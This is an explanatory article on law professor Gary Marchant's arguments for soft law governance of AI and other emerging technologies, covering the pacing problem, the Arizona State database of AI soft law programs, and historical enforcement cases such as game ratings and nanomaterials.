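# Gary Marchant on Soft Law for AI and Emerging Technologies

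## The pacing problem and the case for soft law, to 2019

Gary Marchant is a professor of law at Arizona State University, where he studies how societies govern new technologies and directs the Center for Law, Science & Innovation. He practiced environmental and administrative law in Washington before joining the university in 1999. He argues that governments cannot write binding rules fast enough for fields such as nanotechnology, gene editing and artificial intelligence (AI), and that weaker rules will have to govern much of the activity in these fields.

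Hard law consists of binding statutes, regulations and treaties that public authorities can enforce. The US Clean Air Act is an example, since a factory that breaks it faces penalties. Soft law sets substantive expectations that government does not directly enforce, through instruments such as principles, codes of conduct, professional guidelines and private standards. For example, the guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research, a professional body, restrict some kinds of experiment and set ethical safeguards for others. Prosecutors cannot charge a scientist for ignoring these guidelines, but a journal may refuse to publish the work.

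### Why law falls behind

Marchant calls the gap the pacing problem. He told ASU News that it arises when "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation" (*The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, 2018). He had earlier set out the idea at length in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), a collection he edited with two Arizona State colleagues, the engineering professor Braden Allenby and the ethicist Joseph Herkert.

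In his own chapter, Marchant argues that technology is speeding up while law is slow and in places getting slower. He cites exponential growth in computing power, internet use and genetics, where the public database GenBank went from 606 DNA sequences in 1982 to more than 108 million in 2009. A legislature can take up only a few issues in a session, often acts only after a disaster, and may then leave the statute unchanged for decades. Agencies have to produce more and more analysis before a regulation will survive in court, a slowdown that scholars call ossification. Courts deliberately follow precedent and can take years to decide a single case.

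Some of the damage comes from laws written as if conditions would not change. In 1990 Congress imposed duties on states that increased with how badly they missed the federal ozone standard. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that standard every five years. When the agency changed it in 1997, the graduated duties no longer made sense, and lengthy litigation and repair followed. The Delaney Clause, a 1958 provision of US food law, banned any additive that caused cancer in test animals. Scientists soon came to think that at least half of all chemicals might do that at a high enough dose, yet the clause remained in force until 1996.

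These cases show that lawmakers are bad at correcting outdated rules. They are weaker evidence that the gap is growing. Marchant called some of his examples anecdotal and acknowledged that scholars dispute how far ossification has gone. Curves of transistor counts or gene sequences also don't measure the number of new legal questions, since a chip with twice as many transistors may need no new rule.

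Delay matters more because law often can't catch up later. In his introduction to the 2011 book, Andrew Askland explains that a technology becomes "locked in" as other systems come to depend on it, and after that even an obviously better design is hard to impose.

Marchant's clearest case was nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a meter. In the 2021 Carnegie Council interview *Enfoques de Derecho indicativo para la gobernanza de la IA*, he described an off-the-record meeting with US federal agencies about fifteen years earlier. Every agency there said it would have to rely on soft law in the short term, alongside whatever existing regulation applied. The agencies needed definitions and measurement methods before they could write new regulations, and they expected getting them to take ten years. For example, an inspector cannot enforce a limit on nanoparticles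 in workplace air if nobody has agreed what counts as a nanoparticle or how to count them.

Standards bodies moved sooner. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set up a nanotechnology committee in 2005, which had published 95 standards by November 2021, according to Johnson and Bowman in *A Survey of Instruments and Institutions Available for the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They rate such standards as the most significant tool for filling the gaps in nanotechnology governance. Marchant wrote in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) that the United States still had no hard law specific to the field. His account of the closed meeting rests on his memory, but what happened afterward fits it. However, the officials forecast a delay of ten years, and a shortage of definitions does not obviously explain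 why it had reached fifteen.

In 2011 soft law was only one remedy on Marchant's list. Others would have made hard law quicker. An agency could issue an uncontroversial rule without a comment period and withdraw it if anyone objected. A legislature could write statutes that expire after a few years, so that it has to review them. It could also hand fast-moving decisions to an independent commission.

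### Treaties and their substitutes

There are fewer options at the international level, because there is no world legislature to speed up. Marchant and Allenby addressed this problem in *Soft law*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2017. They start from politicians' frequent demand that nations align their rules for a new technology. They list ten reasons for wanting this and argue that the method of aligning rules should depend on the reason for doing it.

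Countries may want to give up a dangerous weapon together because none will do so alone. They may also want to share the cost of a common goal, such as slowing climate change, or to stop pollution from crossing borders. Mismatched approvals for genetically modified food have blocked shipments and caused billions of dollars in damage. Patients travel abroad for treatments that their own countries restrict. Companies would rather meet one safety-testing rule than a different one in every market. Regulators can also save effort by sharing work, as when the countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, divided up the testing of 13 nanomaterials.

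They think treaties are poorly suited to most of this, because negotiators need years to write one and struggle to amend it when the technology changes. In the early 2000s the United Nations tried to draft a ban on human cloning. Every nation opposed cloning a human being in theory, but the effort failed, largely because the delegates could not agree on what cloning was or how to enforce a ban.

Cybersecurity is harder still. A useful treaty would need at least the United States, Russia and China. Soldiers can recognize poison gas on a battlefield, but whether hidden code in a power grid is a crime or an act of war depends on the intent behind it. The three countries' interests also diverge. The United States has the strongest conventional forces and an economy that depends on networks, so it mainly wants defense. Russia and China have built strategies around cyber operations and have strong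 incentives to keep them.

Johnson and Bowman report a similar pattern in biotechnology, where Canada, the United States and Australia had not ratified the Cartagena Protocol, the treaty on trade in genetically modified organisms. They also describe a success, the World Health Organization's tobacco convention of 2003. That agreement dealt with one hazard that epidemiologists had already documented, which is rarely possible with an emerging technology.

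So Marchant and Allenby turn to informal instruments. ISO's standards for handling nanomaterials are not directly binding, but many international contracts and some insurers require compliance. Regulators from more than 20 countries met three times to discuss nanotechnology, and Marchant and Allenby credit the meetings with bringing national policies somewhat closer together. For Crispr, a cheap method of editing genes, they suggest a different tool for each concern: shared risk-assessment principles for crops, talks between regulators in neighboring countries for modified mosquitoes that fly across borders, and professional guidelines for human gene editing.

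Soft law works better for stem cells than for cyberwar. The soft law successes in the article come from fields where scientists, companies or regulators had something to gain from a common rule. If Russia and China would refuse a treaty that took away a useful weapon, or sign it and cheat, they would have even less reason to follow a voluntary guideline. Marchant and Allenby think soft law is the most likely way to gain some control over cyber conflict in the short run, but they don't name any cyber guideline that has worked.

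### The 2019 argument for AI

Marchant (2019), in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, carried the argument over to AI. He was answering people who wanted ordinary regulation, among them Elon Musk, who had tweeted that government should regulate AI "like we do food, drugs, aircraft & cars". Marchant's case against has five premises:

1. AI develops faster than any traditional regulatory system can follow.
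2. Its applications cut across industries and across the jurisdictions of many agencies, which makes a coordinated response difficult.
3. Many of its risks fall outside every agency's remit. He lists unemployment, relationships between people and machines, biased algorithms, and existential risk from a future superintelligence.
4. Nobody can say with confidence what the risks and benefits will be or where the technology is heading, so regulators have little basis for deciding in advance.
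5. Governments compete with one another over AI and do not want to hold back their own industries.

He concluded that comprehensive regulation would not come for some time, unless a disaster provoked poorly suited regulation, and that soft law would fill the gap by default. The forecast was right about the US Congress but wrong about the European Union, which adopted its AI Act in 2024. Marchant still wanted hard law for whatever "slivers" of AI regulators could handle, and he expected some soft law to become statute as people gained experience with it. In the meantime, he considered soft law a "second best solution" and often "the only game in town".

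Most of the advantages Marchant lists for soft law are the reverse of the shortcomings he sees in regulation. A standards body or a company can adopt and revise soft law quickly, without formal rulemaking. Several groups can try different approaches at once. The limits that Congress puts on an agency's authority do not apply, so a code can address any concern, and it can apply in every country. Soft law may also lead the parties to collaborate, where regulation would make them adversaries.

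Marchant sees soft law's core weakness as the lack of any obligation to comply, so the "bad guys" can ignore rules that the "good guys" follow. Some firms adopt principles for show, a practice that critics call ethics washing. The wording is often too vague for anyone to measure compliance, and soft law reassures the public less than regulation does. Because soft law is easy to write, there are also many overlapping programs. Marchant and the ethicist Wendell Wallach proposed a coordinating committee to keep track of them, though Marchant admitted that he did not know who would fund or staff it. He thought insurers, journals and courts could provide some enforcement.

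One of these weaknesses, vagueness, follows from one of Marchant's own premises. He grants that it is partly inevitable, because AI is so varied and its future so uncertain that precise requirements are difficult or impossible to write. That is a problem for anyone who writes rules. If a regulator does not know enough about a system to draft a clear regulation, a standards committee probably does not know enough to draft a clear standard. The committee can correct its mistakes sooner, but this is a smaller advantage than knowing what to require.

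Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst long associated with the free-market Mercatus Center, welcomes the shift to soft law, which Marchant only tolerates. Hagemann, Skees and Thierer, in *Soft Law for Hard Problems* (2018), describe "the twilight of the traditional regulatory system" and its gradual replacement by informal mechanisms. A Mercatus Center article on driverless cars borrows Marchant and Allenby's definition of soft law and presents it as an adaptable alternative to regulation. Thierer (2022), in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, calls soft law the "new normal" and suggests that decentralized methods may suit fast-moving technology better. But he acknowledges, in *"Soft Law" & Emerging Tech Governance*, that soft law has shortcomings and operates in the shadow of hard law. If Congress recovered its ability to legislate, Marchant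 would want it to take over much of the work, and Thierer presumably would not.

### Slow law as a political choice

Meg Leta Jones, a scholar of law and technology, rejects the pacing problem as a starting point. Jones (2017), in *Does Technology Drive Law*, cites the 2011 book and classes the pacing problem as technological determinism, the belief that technology advances by its own logic and society has to adjust. If the features of a technology drove the law, she reasons, the same sequence of disruption and legal repair should appear wherever the technology arrived. She looks at the printing press, cameras, computers, the internet and drones in different countries and finds the histories varied, messy and political. She argues that scholars who accept the pacing problem and propose legal fixes for each new device make themselves less relevant than they need to be.

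Ryan Calo, a law professor whose earlier work on robots Jones criticizes, has since made a related point. He told Tech Policy Press, in *Ryan Calo wants to change the relationship between law and technology*, that technology daunts lawmakers by "posing as inevitable when in fact it's contingent".

Nanotechnology partly supports Jones's argument. Definitions and measurements were as difficult in Brussels as in Washington, yet Johnson and Bowman note that the European Union and New Zealand wrote binding rules for a few specific applications. Marchant's premises about AI also seem to include both facts about the technology and policy choices. No legislature can eliminate the technology's rapid pace or the uncertainty about it, but Congress drew the boundaries between agencies and could redraw them, and reluctance to burden a domestic industry is a policy choice. Marchant reports two more such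 choices from 2018, neither made after an attempt to legislate had run out of time. The European Commission declined to propose new AI rules that many members of the European Parliament had wanted, and a House of Lords committee advised that general AI regulation would be inappropriate "at this stage".

Marchant can accept much of this and keep his conclusion, because an engineer or insurer who has to make a decision this year cannot undo gridlock, whatever its cause. In the Carnegie Council interview he called the absence of any comprehensive US regulation in the near future "just a fact". That is a good reason for a company to adopt a standard now, but a much worse reason for a legislator to wait, since legislators who believe that law cannot keep up will help to make it true. The 2019 paper leaves out the 2011 remedies for quicker lawmaking, which would have been relevant to legislators.

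*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) disputes the common view that rapid technological change calls for equally rapid lawmaking, and treats hasty law as the greater danger. Marchant had conceded part of this in 2011, when he wrote that early regulation can lock in an inferior technology and that regulating nanotechnology as a whole would have been premature.

How much a lag matters depends on the harms it causes. In 2007 the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses separated four problems: a new risk may have no rule, people may not know how an old rule applies, a rule may cover too much or too little, or it may have become obsolete. Marchant cites her list, but it narrows his case. Soft law can supply a missing precaution, but it cannot settle what a statute means or repeal one that no longer makes sense, such as the Delaney Clause.

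Paul Nemitz, an adviser at the European Commission whom Marchant names among the advocates of traditional regulation, objects to soft law for reasons that have little to do with speed. In *Constitutional democracy and technology in the age of artificial intelligence*, Nemitz (2018) treats the concentration of digital power as a threat to democracy and the "lawless Internet" as a lesson. He asks which problems of AI society can leave to ethics and which need rules that, unlike voluntary codes, are enforceable and have the legitimacy of a democratic process.

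Marchant replied in the Carnegie Council interview that European skeptics mistake soft law for industry self-regulation. Governments write a great deal of it, and the EU's own draft AI rules made room for codes of conduct. He added that every program he worked on in ten years as a regulatory lawyer had serious flaws, such as keeping small firms out, massive noncompliance, or rules for things that no longer existed. His reply addresses the charge of hypocrisy better than the charge about legitimacy. Voters can hold an elected government responsible for its guidelines, but not the members of a standards committee, and Johnson and Bowman warn that participation fees can keep out groups that cannot afford them.

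Hard law's delays leave room for soft law, but they don't show that soft law changes what anyone does. In the 2011 book, Brian Rappert, who had worked on codes of conduct meant to keep life scientists from contributing to biological weapons, found that the codes had mostly written down existing practice and had seldom changed behavior. He still thought drafting them was worthwhile because it raised awareness and helped people build a shared agenda.

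Marchant defends soft law by comparing it with the alternatives. In the Carnegie Council essay, he wrote that waiting for legislation is neither reasonable nor responsible, and that soft law may be the worst form of governance except for all the others. That is a low standard, though a fair one for a stopgap, and soft law still has to do better than existing statutes and lawsuits would have done without it. The 2019 paper describes many soft law programs for AI but does not measure their effects.

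## The Arizona State database of AI soft law, 2019 to 2021

Marchant next set out to learn how much soft law for AI existed and what it contained. He worked with Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, a policy researcher formerly of the RAND Corporation. In 2021 they released a database of 634 soft law programs, which had taken them about a year and a half to build, according to the ASU College of Law. Each program is a single instrument, such as a company's principles or a government's guidelines for testing driverless cars.

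### How they built it

Gutierrez and Marchant carried out a scoping review, a survey that maps what exists on a subject, usually without grading its quality. Their spreadsheet *Procurement in AI Soft Law Governance Programs*, which reuses part of the database, gives three conditions for inclusion. A program had to fit their definition of soft law and emphasize the governance or management of some AI method or application, and its issuer had to have published it by December 31, 2019.

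They described each program with 14 variables, such as its year and country of origin, and labeled its text under 15 themes and 78 sub-themes. For example, they found passages on 10 themes and 18 sub-themes in the OECD's AI principles. A professional body that wants to write rules on autonomous weapons can use the labels to look up what others have written on the subject.

The Charles Koch Foundation, whose industrialist founder has long supported free-market causes, funded the project. Arizona State University's *Advancing Soft Law Governance for Artificial Intelligence* lists a grant of $460,000 for September 2019 to June 2022. The university's *Soft Law Governance of Artificial Intelligence Phase 2* lists a second grant of $430,000 for later work from January 2023 to August 2024. Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021) name the foundation as funder in their introduction to a journal issue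 of articles from the project. Johnson and Bowman, whose survey is one of those articles, state that the funder had no part in designing the study, collecting or analyzing data, or deciding to publish.

The database is public, so anyone can check its counts. Its main finding is unfavorable to soft law, though a foundation that prefers light regulation might well welcome evidence that there are many alternatives.

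### What the programs are and who issues them

Gutierrez and Marchant sorted the programs into seven types. The counts come from *Soft law 2.0*, a summary of the project on the OECD's AI policy website.

| Type of program | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations and strategies | 344 | 54.3% |
| Principles | 158 | 24.9% |
| Standards | 60 | 9.5% |
| Professional guidelines or codes of conduct | 23 | 3.6% |
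| Partnerships | 21 | 3.3% |
| Certification or voluntary programs | 16 | 2.5% |
| Voluntary moratoria or bans | 12 | 1.9% |
| Total | 634 | 100% |

Almost four in five programs are recommendations, strategies or principles, which are usually the least specific kinds. Certification, which checks a product or company against a list of requirements, is rare. About half of the standards concern autonomous vehicles, according to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark in *Regulatory Markets* (2023).

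Governments were the largest source of these programs. In Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, Gutierrez and Marchant report that public bodies acting alone created 36% of them. Alliances of governments, firms and non-profits created 21%, and alliances of non-profits and firms created 12%.

The issuers of these programs varied by region. In the United States, governments acting alone issued 24% of programs, firms alone 23%, and alliances of firms and non-profits 21%. In Europe, governments alone issued 51% and firms alone just over 1%. Alliances of governments, firms and non-profits issued half of the international programs. Counting alliances, governments took part in about 43% of U.S. programs, 81% of European programs and 81% of international programs.

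Gutierrez attributed the transatlantic difference to philosophy, telling Carnegie Council that Europe takes a more precautionary approach and the United States a more hands-off one. How he and Marchant categorized the programs may also explain part of it. The European percentages are consistent with a total of about 70 programs, only one of them from a firm acting alone. The Brookings article lists the United Kingdom separately from Europe, so "Europe" may exclude programs that the researchers filed under individual countries. In that case, the comparison is between American companies and agencies and pan-European institutions, which are mostly governmental.

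About 90% of the programs came out between 2017 and 2019. The oldest dates from 2001, and only 20 appeared before 2015. The programs came from more than 60 countries and regions, but the United States, Europe and international organizations accounted for about 54% of them. Sub-Saharan Africa (only Kenya and Mauritius) and South Asia (only India) had the fewest.

The leading theme was education and the displacement of labor, with 815 labeled passages. A long national strategy that mentions jobs repeatedly adds more to that count than a one-page statement does. The share of programs that mention a subject better shows how widespread concern about it was, and by that measure the leading sub-theme was general transparency, at 43%.

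### Guidelines for driverless cars

Gutierrez gave Carnegie Council two reasons why a government that can pass laws would choose to issue guidelines: to warn firms that hard law is coming, and to tell them what it expects of them.

He gave the example of fully autonomous vehicles. He and Marchant found guidelines for developing, testing and launching them in 14 or 15 countries. In 2021 nobody could buy such a car, though many companies were testing them. The guidelines suggested what companies should do and what information they should report, but no national regulation specified exactly how to proceed. This approach lets a transport ministry learn from the tests before it sets a rule on, for example, how a car must hand control back to its driver.

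This is a sensible use of soft law, but it gives only limited support to the argument that technology develops faster than legislation. Johnson and Bowman include autonomous vehicles among the technologies that countries can regulate effectively at the national level, because jurisdictional boundaries are clear. A car drives on one country's roads at a time, and that country already licenses drivers and approves vehicles. The guidelines therefore look more like a decision to wait for better information than a sign that legislation could not keep up. The wait can be long, as in Australia, where officials are still finalizing the binding framework under an action plan that runs from 2024 to 2027, according to Dentons' *Global Guide to Autonomous Vehicles*.

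### How many have a way to carry them out

Gutierrez and Marchant also looked for any public mention of how an organization would implement or enforce its program. They found a mention for 31% of the programs, or roughly 197, and none for the other 437 or so.

They classified the mechanisms they found in two ways. A mechanism is internal if it relies on the organization's own resources and external if it relies on third parties. It is a lever if it is an action or tool, and a role if it consists of people whose job is to put the program into effect. Suppose a hospital adopts principles for software that reads X-rays:

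- Internal lever: the hospital trains its radiologists to recognize the software's typical errors.
- External lever: an independent auditor checks whether the hospital follows its principles. The hospital could also use its leverage as a customer and refuse to buy from suppliers that ignore them.
- Internal role: one senior doctor acts as the "champion" who is responsible for the principles.
- External role: a committee of outside experts supervises how the hospital uses the software.

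Levers and roles overlap somewhat. Committees are roles in *Soft law 2.0* but levers in the Brookings article, and an ethics board could reasonably be either. The distinction between internal and external mechanisms matters more, because a hospital can quietly drop its own training course but would find it harder to silence an auditor who has found a problem. *Transitioning From Ideas to Action* (Gutierrez 2021) presents the mechanisms as options for organizations that have already decided that enforcement is in their interest.

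The classification describes who operates a mechanism but not how well it works. A program counts toward the 31% whether it has a training course or a full independent audit. Marchant acknowledged to Carnegie Council that the mechanisms were not equally effective, so the share of programs with a strong one is presumably well below 31%.

82% of the programs were aimed at people outside the issuer's organization, either alone or together with its own staff. The rest, including Google's AI principles and Deutsche Telekom's guidelines, were aimed only at the issuer's staff. Google can discipline an employee who ignores its principles, but a think tank that publishes principles for the whole industry has no such power and needs an insurer, a customer or a regulator to adopt them.

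Marchant concluded that soft law was in crisis because there were "just too many principles and not enough implementation". He and Gutierrez proposed that future programs should include incentives and mechanisms from the start, an approach they called Soft Law 2.0.

### Limits of the counts

The 31% figure covers only what organizations disclosed. Gutierrez pointed out that some programs may have mechanisms that organizations did not post online, which would make the true share higher. The true share could also be lower, since a company can announce an ethics committee that never meets.

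The large number of strategies creates a different problem. In a national AI strategy, a government may promise money for research and worker retraining without requiring anything of companies. Counting such a document as a rule that lacks enforcement makes little sense. Strategies and recommendations make up 344 of the 634 programs, and education and jobs are prominent themes, which suggests that many are of this kind.

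Judging by the published totals, the strategies could account for much of the shortfall, but not all of it. If all of the roughly 197 programs with a mechanism were among the 290 outside the strategies category, about 68% of those 290 would have one, compared with 31% overall. Even then, some 93 principles, standards and codes would have none.

The database also counts every program once, whatever its influence. The OECD's principles, which 42 countries had adopted by 2021, count the same as a page on a small company's website. This makes the database a poor measure of how much AI activity soft law covers, because a few widely used standards could matter more than hundreds of statements that nobody consults. Marchant made a similar point from a company's perspective when he asked how any firm could choose among 600-odd programs, since it couldn't follow them all.

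The researchers searched mainly for programs in English and used Google Translate for others they came across, so a Korean ministry's guidelines were easier to miss than an American agency's. The finding that rich countries write most soft law is probably right, since they also develop most of the technology, but the exact shares deserve little confidence.

The most serious gap for Marchant's wider argument is that the database does not measure compliance. It records whether an organization described a mechanism, but a researcher would need other evidence, such as audits or interviews with engineers, to learn whether anyone behaved differently. The database therefore cannot show that programs with mechanisms work or that programs without them fail. A program without a formal mechanism may still work if companies want to follow it, as they often do with technical standards that make their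 products compatible.

Published summaries also differ on some figures. The share of programs from governments is 36% in the Brookings article, about a third in *Soft law 2.0* and "40-something percent" in the Carnegie Council interview. Estimates of the share with mechanisms range from about 30% to a third. *Soft law 2.0* dates just over 94% of programs to 2015 to 2019, but it counts only 20 programs before 2015, which would make the share almost 97%. Undated documents may explain the difference. Most of the other discrepancies look like rounding or imprecise recall, and none changes the overall findings.

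### Newer inventories

Gutierrez and Marchant called the database a snapshot, and they do not appear to have extended it beyond 2019. In July 2021, Gutierrez guessed that organizations might already have issued another 200 programs. The database also omits everything that governments and companies wrote in response to ChatGPT, which was released almost three years after the cutoff. Work from 2026 still relies on the database's count, including the updated article by Hadfield and Clark and *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026).

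The best-known newer collection is AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, which researchers at Georgetown and Purdue universities launched in July 2024. According to Arnold, Schiff and colleagues in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, it covers laws, regulations and standards that deal directly with AI, but leaves out older general laws, such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964, even where they apply to AI. An annotator labels each document with up to 77 codes, including codes for incentives to comply, and a second annotator reviews the labels. In a test on 21 documents, separate pairs of annotators generally agreed, though much less on some codes than on others.

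AGORA has grown to more than 1,000 documents, according to CSET's *Expanded Collaboration to Boost Critical AI Governance Data and Tracking Tool*, and its maintainers released a new version in June 2026. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* cautions that most of these documents are US government proposals, many of them federal bills. Researchers could use AGORA to study what American legislators want to require, but it cannot replace the Arizona State database or show whether the 31% figure has improved.

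Other inventories are narrower. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* reports that in 2024 Marchant and a colleague named Faveri compiled more than 1,400 AI standards from four standards bodies. That is over twenty times the 60 standards in the earlier database, though a search devoted to standards would have found more in any year. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, has since set up a shared database of AI standards with other bodies, which it describes in *AI Standards for Global Impact*. For *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Machado and colleagues (2026) had outside reviewers help verify their findings for each jurisdiction, a useful safeguard for documents in unfamiliar languages.

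In 2021 Gutierrez and Marchant predicted that soft law would be the dominant form of AI governance "for the foreseeable future". They could not test this with their database, because it contained no hard law for comparison. Hadfield and Clark date the first calls for more formal regulation to around 2020 and describe growing urgency after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) likewise treats the dominance of soft law as an early stage and describes a field that now includes voluntary guidelines and binding laws.

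## Indirect enforcement and "Soft Law 2.0", 2019 to 2023

Critics of AI soft law often accuse companies of ethics washing, and Marchant accepts much of the charge. He told Carnegie Council in 2021 that "there is no question that occurs", with both AI and earlier technologies, and that industry had earned the public's distrust. He cited Boeing, Theranos, Facebook's dealings with Cambridge Analytica, and Google's firing of some of its ethicists. Given that record, he said, a company can't expect to satisfy people by announcing its principles for ethical AI.

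His reply is Soft Law 2.0, a proposal to build incentives and mechanisms into a program from the start. In *Soft law 2.0* he and Gutierrez suggest making compliance a condition of something organizations need, such as insurance, a grant or publication in a leading journal. Independent certification, rankings and labels could also put a company's reputation at stake. They returned to the idea in a 2023 law review article with the same main title.

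Any mechanism that a company runs by itself is open to the same criticism, so answering it depends on outsiders who have a reason to check on the company and can withhold something it wants.

### Lessons from older technologies

Before building the database, the Arizona State project commissioned histories of soft law in four other fields, which appeared in a 2020 issue of the law journal Jurimetrics. According to ASU News' *ASU experts produce special Jurimetrics issue on soft law*, Cary Coglianese of the University of Pennsylvania covered environmental technologies, Diana Bowman nanotechnology, Yvonne Stevens the life sciences, and Adam Thierer information technology. Gutierrez, Marchant and Tournas then compared the four in *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Historical Uses of Soft Law Governance* (2020).

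Marchant described the record as "really mixed", with some successes and many failures. Gutierrez told Carnegie Council that the successful programs had one of three incentives behind them:

- Government issues the soft law, and organizations follow it because they expect hard law if they don't.
- An industry writes its own rules to keep hard law away.
- Organizations gain something directly, such as a better reputation or protection in a lawsuit.

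The first two depend on a government that might legislate, but Marchant himself argues that comprehensive AI regulation in the United States is a distant prospect. A company that believes him has less reason to fear regulation as the alternative to soft law. The reasoning also risks being circular, because it is easy to decide after a program has failed that the incentives must have been too weak.

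Video game ratings are the standard example of successful soft law. In *Soft Law in U.S. ICT Sectors* (2020), Thierer describes how parents' complaints about violent games led to congressional hearings and then to bills that would have limited children's access. The industry responded in 1994 by creating the Entertainment Software Rating Board, which labels each game by age group and content. Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo later built controls into their consoles that let parents block games by rating.

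Labels alone did little to stop sales to children. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, sent unaccompanied 13- to 16-year-olds into stores to try to buy games rated for people 17 and older. In 2000, six years after the ratings began, 85% of them succeeded. That figure fell to 69% in 2003, 42% in 2005 and 13% in 2012. The 2012 result was the best of any entertainment industry the FTC tested, compared with 24% for tickets to R-rated films and 47% for music with a warning label. Some of the decline after 2005 may come from the choice of stores, since the 2005 survey included local sellers, which were much laxer, while the 2012 survey covered national and regional chains. Even so, national sellers had let 35% of the children buy in 2005.

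The threat of legislation probably helped start the system, but it doesn't explain everything that followed. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled against state restrictions on game sales, yet the FTC found the same 13% in 2012 as in 2010. By then stores had trained their clerks, and a federal agency was publishing results by chain. The rule was also unusually easy to check, by sending a teenager to try to buy a game.

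Thierer contrasts this with the attempt in the late 1990s to label the whole web. Site owners were supposed to rate their own pages so that browsers could filter them. Few were willing or able to keep labeling pages that changed constantly, and the schemes' sponsors eventually gave up. Games had reached buyers through three console makers and a few large chains, but websites reached their readers without going through any such company.

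### The nanomaterials program

A US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) program failed in a more instructive way. In January 2008, the EPA invited companies to report what they knew about the nanoscale materials they made, imported or used. A second, more demanding part of the program asked them to help produce new safety data. The EPA contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations directly and promoted the program at over 30 meetings.

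According to EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009), 29 companies or associations had reported on 123 materials by December 2008, and four companies had joined the program's second part. The agency compared the early reports with two public inventories and estimated that companies had left out about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on sale. Very few reports included studies of toxicity or of what happens to a material in the environment. EPA concluded that most companies "are not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials". A similar British program had drawn 11 submissions in about two years.

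The 90% figure is rough because the inventories included foreign products and others that the relevant statute exempts, and EPA had to guess which materials were actually commercial. But participation would still be low after any plausible correction, since there were only four volunteers.

EPA nevertheless called the program successful, because the agency had learned things in less than a year that it would not otherwise have known. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, disagreed in *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009). Both assessments are defensible, because the program gave regulators a useful first look at the industry but would have been a poor substitute for a rule.

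Companies that took part had to do paperwork and perhaps pay for tests, and they gained little beyond some credit for good citizenship. They also risked a penalty, because EPA used what it learned to pursue several companies that still needed to file legally required notices. Mandatory rules were possible throughout, so a vague threat of hard law was evidently not enough.

Better rewards don't necessarily solve the problem. Coglianese's *Government Clubs* found that EPA paired larger rewards with stricter admission in its voluntary environmental programs, and that fewer companies then joined. He attributes the pairing to the political risk of praising businesses that the agency is supposed to regulate. Soft Law 2.0 could face the same trade-off, because each requirement that makes a program more credible also gives companies a reason to stay out.

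Joining a voluntary program also does not guarantee much change. *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash 2016), a review of research on voluntary environmental programs, reports that even the studies that detect an effect on companies' behavior generally find a small one. In *Environmental Soft Law as a Governance Strategy*, written for the Jurimetrics issue, Coglianese (2020) examined ISO's environmental management standard, forest certification and the LEED standard for energy-efficient buildings. All three are well-established programs of the kind Marchant would like to see for AI, but Coglianese still concluded that soft law "can also be quite limited in what it actually achieves".

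### A broken promise and the people who could punish it

Marchant listed possible enforcers of soft law for AI in 2019, and he and Gutierrez developed the list over the next four years. Each enforcer would need a motive to act, a way to learn of a violation and enough power to influence the company.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. It publishes a code of conduct promising to test every version for racial and sex bias and to withhold any version that fails. A year later it skips the test to meet a deadline.

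Marchant suggests that a board committee, or a separate ethics committee, could take responsibility for compliance. Directors have the power to replace the chief executive, but most of what they know comes from managers, who in this case skipped the test. Directors also answer to shareholders, who may benefit from the early release as long as nothing goes wrong. Marchant told Carnegie Council that soft law had worked better where top executives supported it and where employees had a fair and safe say. An engineer who can report the missing test directly to the board would give it the information it lacks.

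**Journals and funders.** If the company's scientists submit a paper about the software, the editors could ask for evidence that they followed the code. Marchant's model is stem cell research, where he says the Nature journals require authors to follow the professional society's guidelines, a strong sanction for scientists whose careers depend on publishing. Editors have a reputation to protect and can demand documents before accepting a paper, but they see the work only after it is done. Funders can act earlier by attaching conditions to a research grant or a government small-business loan. For academic work, Marchant adds that universities could make compliance part of a professor's annual evaluation or broaden the role of the committees that already review risky biological experiments.

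These measures would have little effect on the hiring company, which can sell software without publishing a paper and may not need a grant if it has private investors. Journals and funders are best placed to govern university research, but most of the harm from hiring software occurs after it leaves the laboratory.

An insurer has a better motive, because it may have to pay the rejected applicants' claims. It could demand proof of bias testing before it renews the company's liability policy. Marchant told Carnegie Council that insurers had set similar conditions for nanotechnology almost "instantly", with "a huge impact" on how companies handled the materials.

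The evidence for that is thin, and some of it comes from Marchant. In *'Soft Law' Mechanisms for Nanotechnology* (2014), he called participation in voluntary risk programs disappointing and proposed insurance as a way to increase it. In *Nanotechnology, Soft Law, Tort Liability and Insurance*, a blog post about the article, he wrote that insurers "should insist" on such programs as a condition of coverage, which suggests that the practice was not yet common.

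Other accounts from the period suggest that most insurers did very little. In 2008 Continental Western, an American insurer, announced that it would exclude nanotubes and nanotechnology "in any form". It cited the resemblance between some carbon nanotubes and asbestos, which had led to enormous claims. Technology Law Source's *First Commercial Insurance Exclusion for Nanotechnology* (2008) pointed out that the wording was broad enough to cover a hollow carbon-fiber fishing rod. Law360's *Evolving Insurance Coverage For Nanotechnology Risks* (2016), a market review by two lawyers, found that exclusions had not become widespread, that many insurers had chosen to "wait and see", and that a typical insurer might not ask whether a product contained nanomaterials.

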